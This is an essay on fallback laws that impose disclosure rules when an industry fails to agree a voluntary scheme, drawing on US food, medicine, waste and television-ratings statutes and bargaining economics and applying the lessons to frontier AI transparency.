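# Laws that take effect if an industry fails to agree a disclosure scheme in time, and their use for frontier AI

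## What a fallback law is and how it is built

In February 1996 the US Congress gave television companies one year to agree on ratings that would warn parents about sexual, violent or indecent programmes. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, would draw up guidelines itself. The industry wrote a system, which the FCC (1998) declared acceptable on 12 March 1998.

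Under a fallback law, the state's own disclosure rules apply, or an authority may write them, if an industry has no acceptable scheme of its own by a set date. The voluntary scheme is the arrangement that the industry writes or joins to keep the state's rules from applying. The trigger is the event or finding that brings those rules into play. Congress passed fallback laws in 1990 for nutrition information about raw fruit, vegetables and fish, and in August 1996 for the leaflets that patients get with prescription medicines. The details of these laws differ considerably, and they determine how much a company risks by doing nothing.

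### The parts

A fallback law usually starts with an invitation. For the medicine leaflets, Congress's *Public Law 104–180* (1996) gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 30 days to ask national bodies representing health professionals, consumers, drug makers, wholesalers and others to work out a long-range plan together. The invitation can also be to follow guidelines that the government writes. In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, Congress had the Secretary write the guidelines and left grocers to follow them. Grocers still had some influence over the text, because the guidelines were due only after a year and had to take into account what shops had done in the meantime.

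A fallback law also sets a date, which can be a deadline for agreeing or a deadline for results. The leaflet law had both. The organisations had 120 days to submit a plan, and the Secretary had until 1 January 2001 to check whether the plan had reached its goals. Congress also allowed for delay by the Secretary. If the Secretary took no action on the plan within 30 days, the industry could keep its protection by starting work on the plan within 60 days of submitting it.

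In all three American laws, the body that judged the industry's scheme was also the one that would have to write or propose something if the scheme failed. This is convenient because the regulator knows the subject, but it also means that a regulator creates work for itself by finding a failure. Under the television law, whose text is in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, a missed deadline had no effect until the FCC determined that the companies had failed. In the leaflet law, Congress limited the Secretary's discretion in the industry's favour by barring the Secretary from withholding acceptance arbitrarily.

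The adequacy test is the standard that the judge applies. The least demanding version requires only that an agreement exist. A stricter one requires that enough firms take part, and the share that must comply for a scheme to stay voluntary is its participation threshold. The nutrition law is the model for this stricter version. It left the voluntary scheme in place as long as there was "substantial compliance" by food retailers, a standard that was not met if a significant number of them ignored the guidelines. The Secretary had to define "substantial compliance" by regulation, considering the size of the retailers and the share of the market that complying shops served.

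A test can also measure the quality of the information. The leaflet law's goals were that 75 percent of people receiving new prescriptions should get "useful" written information by 2000, and 95 percent by 2006. Congress partly defined "useful" by requiring the plan to provide for information that was scientifically accurate, non-promotional, specific enough to inform the patient, and legible. Checking that an agreement exists is quick, and checking participation requires a survey. Checking quality requires both a survey and a decision about what counts as quality, which the industry and its critics may well dispute.

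The fallback can be a binding rule, or it can be weaker and only give a regulator back a power that the law had suspended. The nutrition law's fallback was a binding rule that would require everyone selling raw produce or fish, except small businesses and a few others, to provide the information, possibly for more foods than the 20 fruits, 20 vegetables and 20 kinds of fish in the guidelines. The leaflet law barred the FDA from putting into force a rule it had already proposed on medication guides, or writing a similar one, as long as the industry had an acceptable plan under way. If the goals weren't met, the bar would lift.

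The last element is monitoring. Without it, firms could agree to a scheme, pass the test and then let the scheme decay. The nutrition law required a first report after 30 months and, if shops passed, a new finding every two years. The leaflet law set a single date for the government's review, but the plan also had to include a way to check the leaflets' quality periodically. The television law set no date for a second review.

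### What happens after the trigger

Suppose the date passes and the scheme has failed. How much is still left for anyone to decide?

The rules in an automatic fallback are already in law and apply without any further decision. A duty to make rules, by contrast, requires a regulator to act but leaves the content of the rules open. Under the nutrition law, if the Secretary found that shops were not complying, the Secretary had to propose regulations at the same time as the finding and issue final ones six months later. Those took effect after another six months, so shops would have had about a year between the finding and the date the rules bound them.

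A discretionary fallback gives an authority a power that it may use after the trigger but does not have to. Australia has relied on this type. According to AustLII's *Online Content and Services*, the Broadcasting Services Act 1992 let the eSafety Commissioner make an industry standard if no industry code existed or the code was deficient. The Australian Government's Online Safety Act (2021) has similar powers to request codes and determine a standard. The European Union's AI Act likewise lets the European Commission impose common rules if no adequate code of practice for AI models is ready in time. The leaflet law is close to this type. Failure restored the Secretary's power to regulate and required the Secretary to seek public comment on other ways to meet the goals, but did not require the Secretary to write a rule.

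Many voluntary schemes are backed only by a political threat. According to FindLaw's *Industry Proposal for Video Rating*, ratings systems often appear during a congressional investigation, a lawsuit or "the looming possibility of legislation". Such a threat has no fixed date or stated test, and no one is responsible for deciding whether the industry has done enough. Carrying it out requires a new law. A discretionary fallback is closer to such a threat than it appears, because the authority can still decide to do nothing. But the legislature has already voted, so one office can act alone.

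One reason not to make every fallback automatic is that someone has to write the rules before anyone knows what the industry will offer. The clearest examples of how legislators have handled this come from laws in which the slow party was a government agency.

### Hammers: laws aimed at a slow agency

American lawyers call these clauses hammers. Like a fallback law, a hammer has a date, a trigger and a set of rules that take effect if the trigger is met. But the agency is the party that can prevent those rules from taking effect, and firms can only urge it to act.

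The best-known fallback requirements are in the 1984 US hazardous waste law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been slow to write rules under an earlier waste act. It had also exempted businesses producing less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, promising to bring in the smaller ones within two to five years. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, say Congress had lost patience with this. It gave the EPA until 31 March 1986 to write standards for businesses producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms a month. If the agency missed the date, requirements in the statute itself would apply until it issued the standards. These businesses would have to send their waste to approved facilities with tracking papers, report shipments that went astray and keep the papers for up to three years. Rosbe and Gulley say the law newly regulated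 more than 130,000 businesses, most of them small ones such as dry cleaners and petrol stations.

Congress set stricter hammers for burying waste, and their severity increased in stages. The *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* required the EPA to work through its list of hazardous wastes and prohibit every method of land disposal that it could not find to be safe. The agency had 45 months to finish the first third of the list, 55 months for two thirds and 66 months for all of it.

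- If it missed either of the earlier dates, the wastes concerned could still go to a landfill or waste pond, but only to one that met strict new technical requirements, and only if the producer certified that no other practical option was available.
- If it missed the last date, any waste it had not dealt with would be banned from land disposal altogether.

This changed what companies wanted from the agency. A firm that expects a costly rule normally gains from delay, but here delay led to a ban. As Rosbe and Gulley point out, the burden therefore fell on the EPA to act before the prohibitions took effect and on industry to press it to do so. They doubted that the agency could keep to the timetable. The EPA (1990) issued the last of its five scheduled rules on 8 May 1990, the day the 66 months ran out. The deadline very likely influenced the timing, though the matching dates don't prove it.

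Automatic fallbacks made the statute very long. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, describes many of the statute's provisions as nearly indistinguishable from the regulations they require the EPA to write. Legislators who want such a fallback have to draft the detailed rules that a regulator would normally write.

A legislature can write a fallback law with less work by adopting a draft that the agency has already published. In 2002 Congress told the FDA to require that drug labelling carry a toll-free telephone number for reporting side effects. The FDA proposed a rule in April 2004 but had not finished it by September 2007. Congress, "apparently frustrated" according to FDA Law Blog's *Congress Requires Action on FDA's Proposed Toll-Free Number Adverse Event Reporting Labeling* (2007), then enacted that the proposed rule would take effect on 1 January 2008 unless the FDA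 issued a final rule first. The FDA did not, and its *Toll-Free Number for Reporting Adverse Events on Labeling for Human Drug Products* (2008) recounts that the proposal took effect "by operation of law", with one change that Congress had ordered for some over-the-counter drugs.

The hammer made the rule law automatically, but the FDA still decided when companies had to obey it. Two days later the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule before 1 January 2009, and it afterwards moved the compliance date to 1 July 2009. The borrowed text also became law while the FDA was still testing its wording on consumers. The study, with 1,674 participants, gave the agency no reason to change the wording, but if the results had been bad, the FDA would have been amending a rule already in force.

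The 1990 nutrition law contains both kinds of clause. For packaged foods, Congress gave the Secretary 24 months to issue final labelling rules. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the proposed rules would count as final. For raw foods, the law used both kinds in sequence. Shops had to comply or face regulation, and if the Secretary found that they had not complied but issued no final rule within the next six months, the proposed rule would count as final.

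Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, concluded that this law's hammer affected how the rules were written. The hammer pushed the FDA to settle key issues. It also strengthened the agency, which wanted to overhaul food labels, against both the firms it regulated and the rest of the executive branch. The likely reason is that the default was the FDA's own proposal, so opponents who stalled the final rule would have got the proposed one. In the waste law, the default was Congress's text, which bound the agency as much as the companies.

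### Disclosure, and what there is to disclose about frontier AI

The American laws, apart from the one on waste, deal with information, whereas the two Australian ones are mainly about harmful or prohibited online content. A disclosure rule lets a company sell its product but requires it to give buyers, the public or an authority information about it. Legislators tend to see this as a light form of regulation. In the television law's findings, Congress described timely information for parents, together with technology for blocking programmes, as a "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored" means of protecting children. The nutrition law is based on the hope that shoppers will choose better if they know what is in their food.

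*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, makes a similar case for AI. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The report argues that transparency would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions, and that it can advance accountability and competition. It judged in June 2025 that the industry had not yet settled on norms of transparency, and it named gaps in what outsiders knew about the data that companies acquire, their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models in use.

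Two kinds of information matter most for a fallback law in this field. Capability information is what a developer knows about its model's abilities, including dangerous ones. For example, a developer might find before release that a new model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Safety information is the evidence that bears on whether the model is safe: test results, safeguards, incidents and risk assessments. It would include a record of how often testers got past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping an attacker find and exploit such flaws. The same test can supply both kinds, but a developer could publish one and withhold the other, for example by advertising its model's programming skill without disclosing anything about its safeguards.

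Some safety information does not exist until people use the model, so Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harms after release. It would collect reports of incidents involving AI, much as the FDA collects reports of side effects by telephone.

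## How a fallback changes what companies will agree to

A company facing a fallback law has to weigh the cost of joining the voluntary scheme against the cost of refusing. The cost of joining is fairly easy to estimate. It includes staff time, testing, printing and perhaps sales lost when customers read the information and buy something else. The cost of refusing is much harder to estimate, because the fallback might arrive next year, in ten years or never. Economists worked out most of the logic of this choice by studying pollution, where governments would offer to hold back a tax or a law if an industry cut its emissions voluntarily. Much of that logic also applies to disclosure. One difference is that regulators can usually measure emissions but often can't tell how good a company's disclosures are.

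### The most an industry will pay

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled negotiations between a regulator and polluters who know that legislation may follow if the talks fail. They found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. A higher probability of legislation generally leads the firm to agree to more clean-up, and a high enough probability can, but won't necessarily, produce the level that is best for society.

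A simplified version of this reasoning, with delay added, gives the industry's condition for agreeing:

cost of the voluntary scheme ≤ p × C / (1 + r)^t

Here C is what the fallback would cost the industry, valued at the date it takes effect. The chance that it will ever apply is p, and t is the number of years until it does. The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which the industry marks down future costs. With C = 100 and r = 7%, the most that the industry will pay for a scheme is roughly:

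| Chance that the fallback applies | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 46 |
| 30% | 28 | 15 |

An automatic fallback with a near date belongs at the top left. A discretionary power that an authority has rarely used, and that would take years of rulemaking and lawsuits to exercise, belongs at the bottom right, even if it would impose the same rules. Making the rules harsher is also a poor substitute for making them likely and quick to take effect. If the legislature tripled C in the bottom-right case, the industry would still pay only about 46.

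The formula treats the industry as one firm that knows p and doesn't mind risk. It also assumes that agreeing to a scheme removes the threat completely, which is doubtful for disclosure because an industry can pay for a scheme and then fail the adequacy test. If the scheme removes only three quarters of the threat, the most the industry will pay falls from 84 to 63. A vague adequacy test therefore makes companies less willing to pay for a scheme, even if its drafters kept it vague to make it demanding.

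Companies can also lobby to lower p, the chance of the fallback. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) treats the threat as a product of politics, while simpler models take it as given. Suppose the fallback would take effect after a one-year delay, and lobbying could cut its chance from 90 to 60 percent. The expected cost of refusing would drop from 84 to 56, so the industry could gain by spending up to 28 on lobbying, which would give the public no information.

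The threat of a law can also come from consumers. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, looked at firms that restrain themselves before anyone has proposed a law. Lobbying for regulation takes consumers money and effort. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to them and the campaign would cost 30. If the firms voluntarily provide slightly more than 20 of that benefit, a law would add less than 30, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the firms avoid having to provide the rest. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that firms cut their releases where membership rose.

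Once a fallback law has passed, the legislature has already acted and campaigners have done most of their work, so firms have to offer more to avoid the state's rules. If the fallback is discretionary, some campaigning remains, because someone has to press the authority to use its power.

The evidence on toxic chemicals is awkward to apply to disclosure. A 1986 federal law already required American plants to report their releases, so campaigners could see what the firms were doing. When the dispute is about information, campaigners may not know what companies are withholding, and they can't easily judge whether a law would be worth campaigning for.

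Segerson's 2018 review of the research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. That fits the formula, but the formula gives only the most an industry would pay. The industry would much rather pay less, and the regulator often allows it to do so.

### Why a regulator settles for less

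Like the industry, a regulator has to compare the scheme on offer with a fallback that might never take effect. The regulator also has to write the fallback rule, which takes staff and hearings and may lead to a lawsuit or an angry letter from the legislators who control the agency's budget.

Suppose that a rule would be worth 100 to the public, that it has a 60 percent chance of surviving, and that it would take four years. At the same discount rate of 7 percent, pressing on is worth about 46. If the effort costs the agency 30, it is left with 16, so it will accept any scheme worth more than that. A scheme worth 20 would then satisfy the agency, even though the public could have expected more than twice as much from the rule. (Taxpayers would have borne some of the agency's costs, but probably not the political ones.)

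An automatic fallback removes most of this problem. The agency doesn't have to write anything, and the chance that the rule applies is close to 100 percent. If the rule takes effect in a year, it is worth about 93. The agency therefore loses nothing by turning down weak offers.

In the bargaining model in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, the state also does better if it discounts the future lightly and has low bargaining costs. The model predicts that when the two sides can settle on any level of emissions, they will choose one above the efficient level. Hansen (1997) warns that an agreement can even raise the industry's compliance costs while leaving society worse off. Hansen found that an effective veto for the legislature would reduce this risk but not remove it.

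Disclosure gives an agency another reason to settle, because readers may never notice that a scheme produces poor information. They don't know what better information would have looked like. When a pollution agreement fails, however, the river is still dirty and people can blame the agency.

### Staying out of the scheme

The analysis so far treats the industry as one company, but each firm decides for itself whether to join and may be tempted to free-ride. Suppose that joining costs a firm 10 and that the scheme will succeed if it joins. If the firm stays out, it pays 20 if the fallback takes effect and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that its absence triggers the fallback, staying out costs it 20 × q on average. The firm therefore stays out when q is below one half, because its average cost is then less than 10.

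A market leader would probably put q high. A firm with a tiny market share might put it near zero, and would be right unless hundreds of other small firms reasoned the same way. Then the scheme would collapse and each of them would pay 20 instead of 10. Segerson and Miceli also found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

A firm's incentive to join depends on the participation threshold. If 80 of an industry's 100 equal firms must join to avoid the fallback law, a firm that expects 85 others to join can stay out without triggering it. If the firm expects exactly 79 others, its own decision determines whether the law takes effect, so it should join. Requiring all 100 to join would make every firm decisive, but a single holdout could then trigger the law for all of them.

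Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether a scheme can survive free-riding, and their answer was more hopeful than one might expect. In their simplest example there are two identical firms, each emitting 10 units, and the regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16. If the firms don't do it voluntarily, a tax of 4 per unit will make them. Any firm that joins the scheme has to make whatever cuts are needed to reach the target, sharing them equally if both join. The firms' profits (firm A's first) are:

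| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm A stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both firms join, each could raise its profit from 96 to 100 by dropping out and leaving the other to make all the cuts. But the remaining firm won't drop out too, because it earns 84 by staying and would earn only 64 under the tax. So exactly one firm joins, and the industry still meets the target.

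Dawson and Segerson then extended this to an industry of any size. A voluntary scheme that meets the target is stable only with the smallest number of members for which membership is still more profitable than the tax. If one more firm left, the scheme would become unprofitable and the tax would take effect, so nobody leaves. The scheme costs society more than the tax would, because a few firms make all the cuts when spreading them across the industry would be cheaper. In the example, total profits before tax are 184 under the scheme and 192 under the tax.

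A tougher target makes the scheme more fragile. If the regulator wants a total of 12, a firm that does all the cutting alone earns 36, the same as it would earn under the tax. It gains nothing by joining alone, so it is also stable for neither firm to join.

This model relies on one firm's contribution being able to replace another's, which is true of cutting pollution but not of disclosure. A ton of pollution that one firm avoids makes up for a ton that another emits, so a few firms can make the cuts for the whole industry. But if a company publishes twice as much about its own product, buyers of a competitor's product still learn nothing about what they are buying. A disclosure scheme with many free-riders therefore has gaps that its members can't fill, even if it passes the participation threshold.

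The firms in the model are also identical and certain that the tax will follow. They join largely to avoid it, whereas the fallback in a disclosure law is usually a rule. Dawson and Segerson briefly considered a regulatory threat. If the threat is an ideal regulation that requires the efficient cut from every firm and takes no money from them, the only stable scheme that meets the target is one that every firm joins, and the industry gains nothing by volunteering. For a disclosure scheme to attract members, then, the state's rule has to cost them more than the scheme would, perhaps by demanding a rigid format or covering more products.

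There is some evidence that the firms that stay out are mainly small. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms where agreements involved trade associations. The agency thought this might not hurt environmental results much but could make agreements unstable. *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* (Carraro, Brau and Golfetto, 2001) examines how to design an agreement when nobody can completely exclude outsiders from its benefits. One option is to reserve some benefits, such as the use of a label, for members. The legislature can also aim the fallback at the firms that stay out. In the example above, a firm that is certain to pay 20 if it stays out will join if joining costs 10.

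Firms that do take part can still weaken a scheme. Manzini (2000) found in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If the same holds for disclosure, a scheme that needs every company's consent will end up close to what the most reluctant company will accept.

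### Agreements at the last minute

A deadline affects when companies agree as well as what they agree to. In one sample of court cases that Williams described in 1983, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day itself. Negotiators have good reasons to wait, because an early concession can look like weakness, and the other side may accept it and ask for more.

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports laboratory experiments in which pairs of anonymous players had a fixed time to divide up the chances in a lottery. If they failed to agree, neither could win anything. Agreements bunched heavily near the deadline. When the experimenters changed the terms of the game, this bunching persisted much more reliably than other results, such as how the players split the chances.

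*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, a later experiment, reports that first proposals, concessions and final settlements were much the same at different levels of time pressure. But under more pressure, players failed to agree more often, especially when their opening proposals were far apart, and they were less likely to settle on an equal split. So a very short deadline may not get better terms from an industry, and it raises the risk of no agreement.

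In theoretical models of bargaining with private information, a worse outcome after the deadline leads to more agreements, and a larger share of them come at the last moment. A legislature that writes a harsh fallback should therefore expect to receive a draft very late, which is a problem if somebody then has to judge it. The players in these experiments were dividing a prize, and a proposed split takes a second to check. A disclosure scheme might run to dozens of pages of definitions, and negotiators in a hurry are likely to leave the hardest ones vague.

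The laboratory deadline was also final. If companies expect an extension, they'll hold back their best offer until they believe no more are coming.

### Defaults that force out information

A legislature could deliberately choose a fallback that nobody wants. The idea comes from contract law. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that when a contract leaves something out, courts should sometimes supply a term the parties would dislike, because this gives people a reason to state the terms they want. They called such a term a penalty default. The usual view had been that courts should supply the term most parties would have chosen.

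Under American sales law, for example, courts generally won't enforce a contract for goods that doesn't state a quantity. Hardly anyone wants that result, so the parties write the quantity down. Another default limits what a carrier owes for a late delivery if the customer never mentioned that a delay would be unusually expensive. A customer with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can take more care or charge more.

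Karkkainen (2006) applied the idea to environmental law in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. Companies usually know more about their pollution than regulators do, or could find out more cheaply. If the government must prove harm before it can act, a company may prefer not to study whether its pollution is harmful. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, reverses this incentive. A business must warn people before exposing them to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, so it can't avoid the requirement by leaving the risk unstudied.

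A fallback law can work in the same way. If the state's rules would impose an expensive test on every product, companies have a reason to show the regulator which products don't need it. But penalty defaults have critics even within contract law. Adler argued that they sort well-informed parties efficiently in a narrower range of cases than Ayres and Gertner had suggested, and that lawmakers will struggle to identify those cases. A more basic limit is that companies facing a harsh default will disclose selectively, choosing the evidence that helps lift the penalty.

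The bargaining models fit disclosure worst when the judge can't tell a thorough scheme from a thin one. Suppose the thorough scheme would cost a company 60, the thin one 20, and the fallback an expected 84. The company would rather pay for the thorough scheme than face the fallback. But because the thin scheme would also pass, the company will choose that one and save 40.

The company will choose the thorough scheme only if the judge has more than about a 48 percent chance of spotting the thin one and triggering the fallback. At that chance, the expected cost of the fallback is 0.48 × 84, which is roughly the 40 the company would save by choosing the thin scheme. Doubling the expected cost of the fallback would halve the necessary chance to 24 percent. If the chance is zero, the company will choose the thin scheme however harsh the fallback is.

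Even an expert reader can find it hard to spot a thin disclosure about frontier AI. A developer might report that its testers found no sign that a model could help someone build malicious software. It could write this after specialists had worked for a month or after an afternoon of half-hearted attempts. To tell the difference, a judge would need to know how the testers worked and preferably see their raw results. A legislature that wants good disclosures may therefore get more from paying for audits than from making the fallback harsher.

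### Should governments use threats at all?

Legal scholars have also argued about whether governments should regulate by threat at all. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) contrasts the practice with the ideal of government by laws rather than by individuals, but accepts that warnings can achieve a regulator's goals without any formal rule. In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2008) examined how legislators can change companies' behavior by threatening a statute that they then never need to pass.

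*Agency Threats* (Wu 2011) gives a qualified defence of agencies' use of informal threats. Wu thought these threats are hard to justify in a mature industry. But when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear, a formal rule may lock in a bad guess for years. If the agency does nothing, the industry will settle its habits without anyone speaking for the public. A warning letter or speech is quick to issue and easy to withdraw.

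Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, rejected nearly all of this. Brito argued that an agency that lacks facts can gather them by opening an inquiry or holding workshops, so it never has to choose between issuing a premature rule and saying nothing. Threats don't solve the problem of ignorance either, because a regulator who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. Brito also objected that Wu can't call threats harmless because companies may ignore them while calling them effective because companies comply.

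One of Wu's own examples of a successful threat shows what worried Brito, who saw it as an official enforcing a speech. In 2004 FCC chairman Michael Powell gave a speech instructing the broadband industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", though no rule required it to. The agency later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month Madison River promised to stop and paid $15,000, without any finding that it had broken the law.

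Brito's other main case is weaker. Brito says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove a company that sold sets of small, powerful magnets as a desk toy out of business. But there were already reports of children swallowing the magnets and suffering blocked intestines, so the agency had a serious reason to act quickly. The case is better evidence that threats can harm companies than that the agency should have waited.

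A fallback law avoids part of the objection. Brito borrows a standard from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted governments bound by rules "fixed and announced beforehand". In a fallback law, the legislature has voted for the threat and published the date, and companies can read the adequacy test, though that helps only if the test is clear. An automatic fallback comes closest to Hayek's standard, but it raises Wu's concern about writing rules before the facts are clear. A discretionary fallback allows time to learn more first, but companies have to guess what one official will do.

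Brito's advice to investigate first is sensible if an agency can get the facts, but in a dispute over disclosure, the companies hold most of them. Unless the agency had the power to demand test results, it would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to hand over.

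## Television programme ratings in the United States

Television ratings are easier to check than most disclosures, because anyone can watch a programme and judge its label. They are also the case where a fallback law looks most successful. The industry had ratings on the air before its deadline, and the FCC later accepted an improved version, though the fallback was probably only part of the reason for the improvement.

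### What the FCC could have done

The ratings clause is in section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which became law on 8 February that year. The same section required new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more to contain a V-chip, a device that reads a code in the signal and blocks programmes with ratings that a parent has excluded. That requirement was unconditional, but the chip could only work if somebody rated the programmes.

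The FCC could act on the ratings themselves only if it found that the industry had failed either to write acceptable rules or to agree to broadcast the ratings. Even if it had made that finding on the first possible day, under the text that the FCC reprints it would first have had to appoint an advisory committee of parents, broadcasters, producers, cable operators and public interest groups, fairly balanced in politics and point of view. The committee would have had a year to report. The FCC could then have issued "guidelines and recommended procedures", which companies would have been free to ignore. The only binding rule it could have made would have required companies to transmit the rating of any programme that already had one, so the rule would not have affected a network that left all its programmes unrated.

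The industry knew that Congress's negotiators did not intend the FCC to require "that any particular program be rated". Three trade associations quoted those words from the conference report, the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attach to a final bill, in a letter reprinted in the FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Revised Industry Proposal for Rating Video Programming* (1997). The associations thought Congress had wanted to avoid a constitutional dispute over making companies display government-approved messages.

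The fallback would therefore have put almost no burden on a company willing to leave its programmes unrated. Official guidelines might have embarrassed such a company, since parents could have asked why it ignored them. Even so, anyone applying the bargaining condition to section 551 alone would have predicted a very modest scheme.

### Six age categories

Television executives met President Clinton at the White House on 29 February 1996, three weeks after the law passed, and agreed to create a ratings system. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) attributes their agreement to political pressure. Many in the industry had opposed the V-chip because they feared losing viewers and advertising, and they kept the option of challenging the law in court. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, who had helped create its film ratings,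 led the group that designed the system.

In December 1996 the group announced six age-based categories, from TV-Y for all children to TV-M (later TV-MA) for mature audiences. The ratings appeared on screen from January 1997. The industry filed the details with the FCC on 17 January, three weeks before the deadline.

Parents' groups objected that the ratings gave an age but no reason for it. *Facing the Future* (Fucci) cites a study of one randomly selected week in which roughly two thirds of prime-time programmes were rated TV-PG. A parent who minded violence but not swearing couldn't tell which of them to avoid. *Audio-visual Industry Announces Ratings Scheme* (Cederqvist, 1997) reports that some critics accused the industry of keeping the ratings ambiguous to protect advertising revenue.

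Valenti replied that labels for content would mislead people. He said an S for sex would apply to both *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*, a family drama, and *Basic Instinct*, and a V for violence to both *The Three Stooges* and *Natural Born Killers*. That is a fair objection to letters alone, but it doesn't rule out combining a letter with an age rating. The industry also cited the volume of work, since some homes received more than 1,500 hours of programming a day. Yet HBO and other premium cable channels were already using ten content labels, including separate ones for mild and graphic violence. Detailed labelling was therefore practical for some channels, though they had fewer programmes to label than the industry as a whole.

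### Content labels, five months after the deadline

Clinton wanted to give the age ratings ten months to work, but at a Senate hearing on 27 February 1997, eleven members of Congress pressed the industry for information about content. Valenti defended the system but conceded that some programmes had the wrong rating. The Senate Commerce Committee then voted 19–1 for a bill from Senator Ernest Hollings that would have made broadcasters either adopt content ratings or show violent programmes only late at night. Another senator proposed making licence renewal depend on broadcasters providing detailed content information.

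In May a House subcommittee discussed the question in Peoria, Illinois, after asking 300 randomly selected families to watch a week of prime-time television. The first speaker, a 17-year-old, complained that a TV-PG episode of *Seinfeld* was "basically about orgasm". Valenti said afterwards that he had heard nothing new but, according to Fucci, industry officials were more willing to compromise in private.

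Senator John McCain, who chaired the Commerce Committee, met the networks privately before the FCC's own hearing, scheduled for 20 June. Fox and some cable channels seemed open to a change, while NBC remained opposed. Vice President Al Gore then publicly called for a V label, and the trade associations broke off the talks over what they called his "unwarranted intervention". They resumed talks within weeks and announced an agreement on 10 July, in a statement that thanked Gore for his help.

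The agreement kept the six age categories and added letters for violence (V), sexual situations (S), coarse language (L) and suggestive dialogue (D), plus FV for fantasy violence in programmes for older children. Each letter's meaning depends on the age category, which largely answers Valenti's objection. For example, V means moderate violence with TV-PG, intense violence with TV-14 and graphic violence with TV-MA.

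Advocacy groups also won five of the 24 seats on the industry's monitoring board, larger on-screen symbols and a promise of independent research once the V-chip was on the market. In return, nine of them, including the American Medical Association and the National PTA, endorsed the system and asked the FCC to approve it quickly. Both sides also agreed to recommend that the V-chip be required to recognise only this system and the film ratings. The FCC later wrote its technical rules that way, so television sets did not have to support the rival rating systems that several groups were developing.

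The deadline can't directly explain the content labels, because it had passed five months earlier. But the FCC was still deciding whether the January version was acceptable, so critics could send it their complaints. The January filing drew 52 formal comments and 3,166 informal ones, and most commenters were concerned that the ratings didn't identify sex, violence or indecency. However, an FCC ruling against the industry would have led only to a committee and optional guidelines.

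The Hollings bill would have hurt networks far more, since a network that refused content ratings could have lost its prime-time audience for violent programmes. The industry's requests in return are the best evidence of what it feared. According to Fucci, executives wanted a three-year moratorium on new legislation about content, and the talks stalled again after they asked for it. The written agreement set no period, but it urged political leaders to let the system proceed "unimpeded by pending or new legislation".

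New legislation was therefore probably the main pressure, though the threat was uncertain because the bills still had to pass and Valenti had promised to go to court "in a nanosecond" if the government intervened. Section 551 helped less directly. It had already led the industry to build a rating system, and improving that system was easier than creating one. The case at the FCC was also still undecided, which kept the dispute open while Congress applied pressure. If the FCC had approved the January version at once, the industry could have told Congress that the matter was closed.

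### How the FCC applied the test

The FCC ruled on 12 March 1998, thirteen months after the deadline. Congress had not defined "acceptable", so the FCC consulted a dictionary in its order, *Implementation of Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1998). The definition ranged from "worth accepting" to "merely adequate". The FCC decided that ratings were acceptable if they met Section 551's specific requirements and Congress's overall goals.

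Under that standard, the FCC rejected requests for more detail, such as a one-to-five scale for violence. It also allowed the industry to leave news, sport and advertisements unrated. Morality in Media, a campaign group, argued that the categories had no objective criteria, but the FCC thought them objective enough for parents to make informed decisions.

The FCC was lenient about the deadline. Congress had asked whether acceptable rules existed by 8 February 1997. The FCC held that the January filing met that date despite the later changes, but it made no finding on whether the January version was acceptable. The industry thus met the deadline with the January system and passed the acceptability test with the revised one. This was probably good for parents, who got the content labels, but it also signalled to companies that a weak first draft would be enough if they improved it before the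 FCC ruled.

Participation raised a harder problem. Black Entertainment Television (BET) refused to rate its programmes, and its president accused the broadcasters of sacrificing free speech to their business interests. NBC used the age categories but not the new letters. Section 551 had no participation threshold, so the FCC had to set its own. It reasoned that Congress couldn't have meant one small station's refusal to make the whole scheme fail, but that participation had to be "sufficiently ubiquitous" for parents to block programmes easily. It found "near-unanimity" because only two national companies were outside the scheme.

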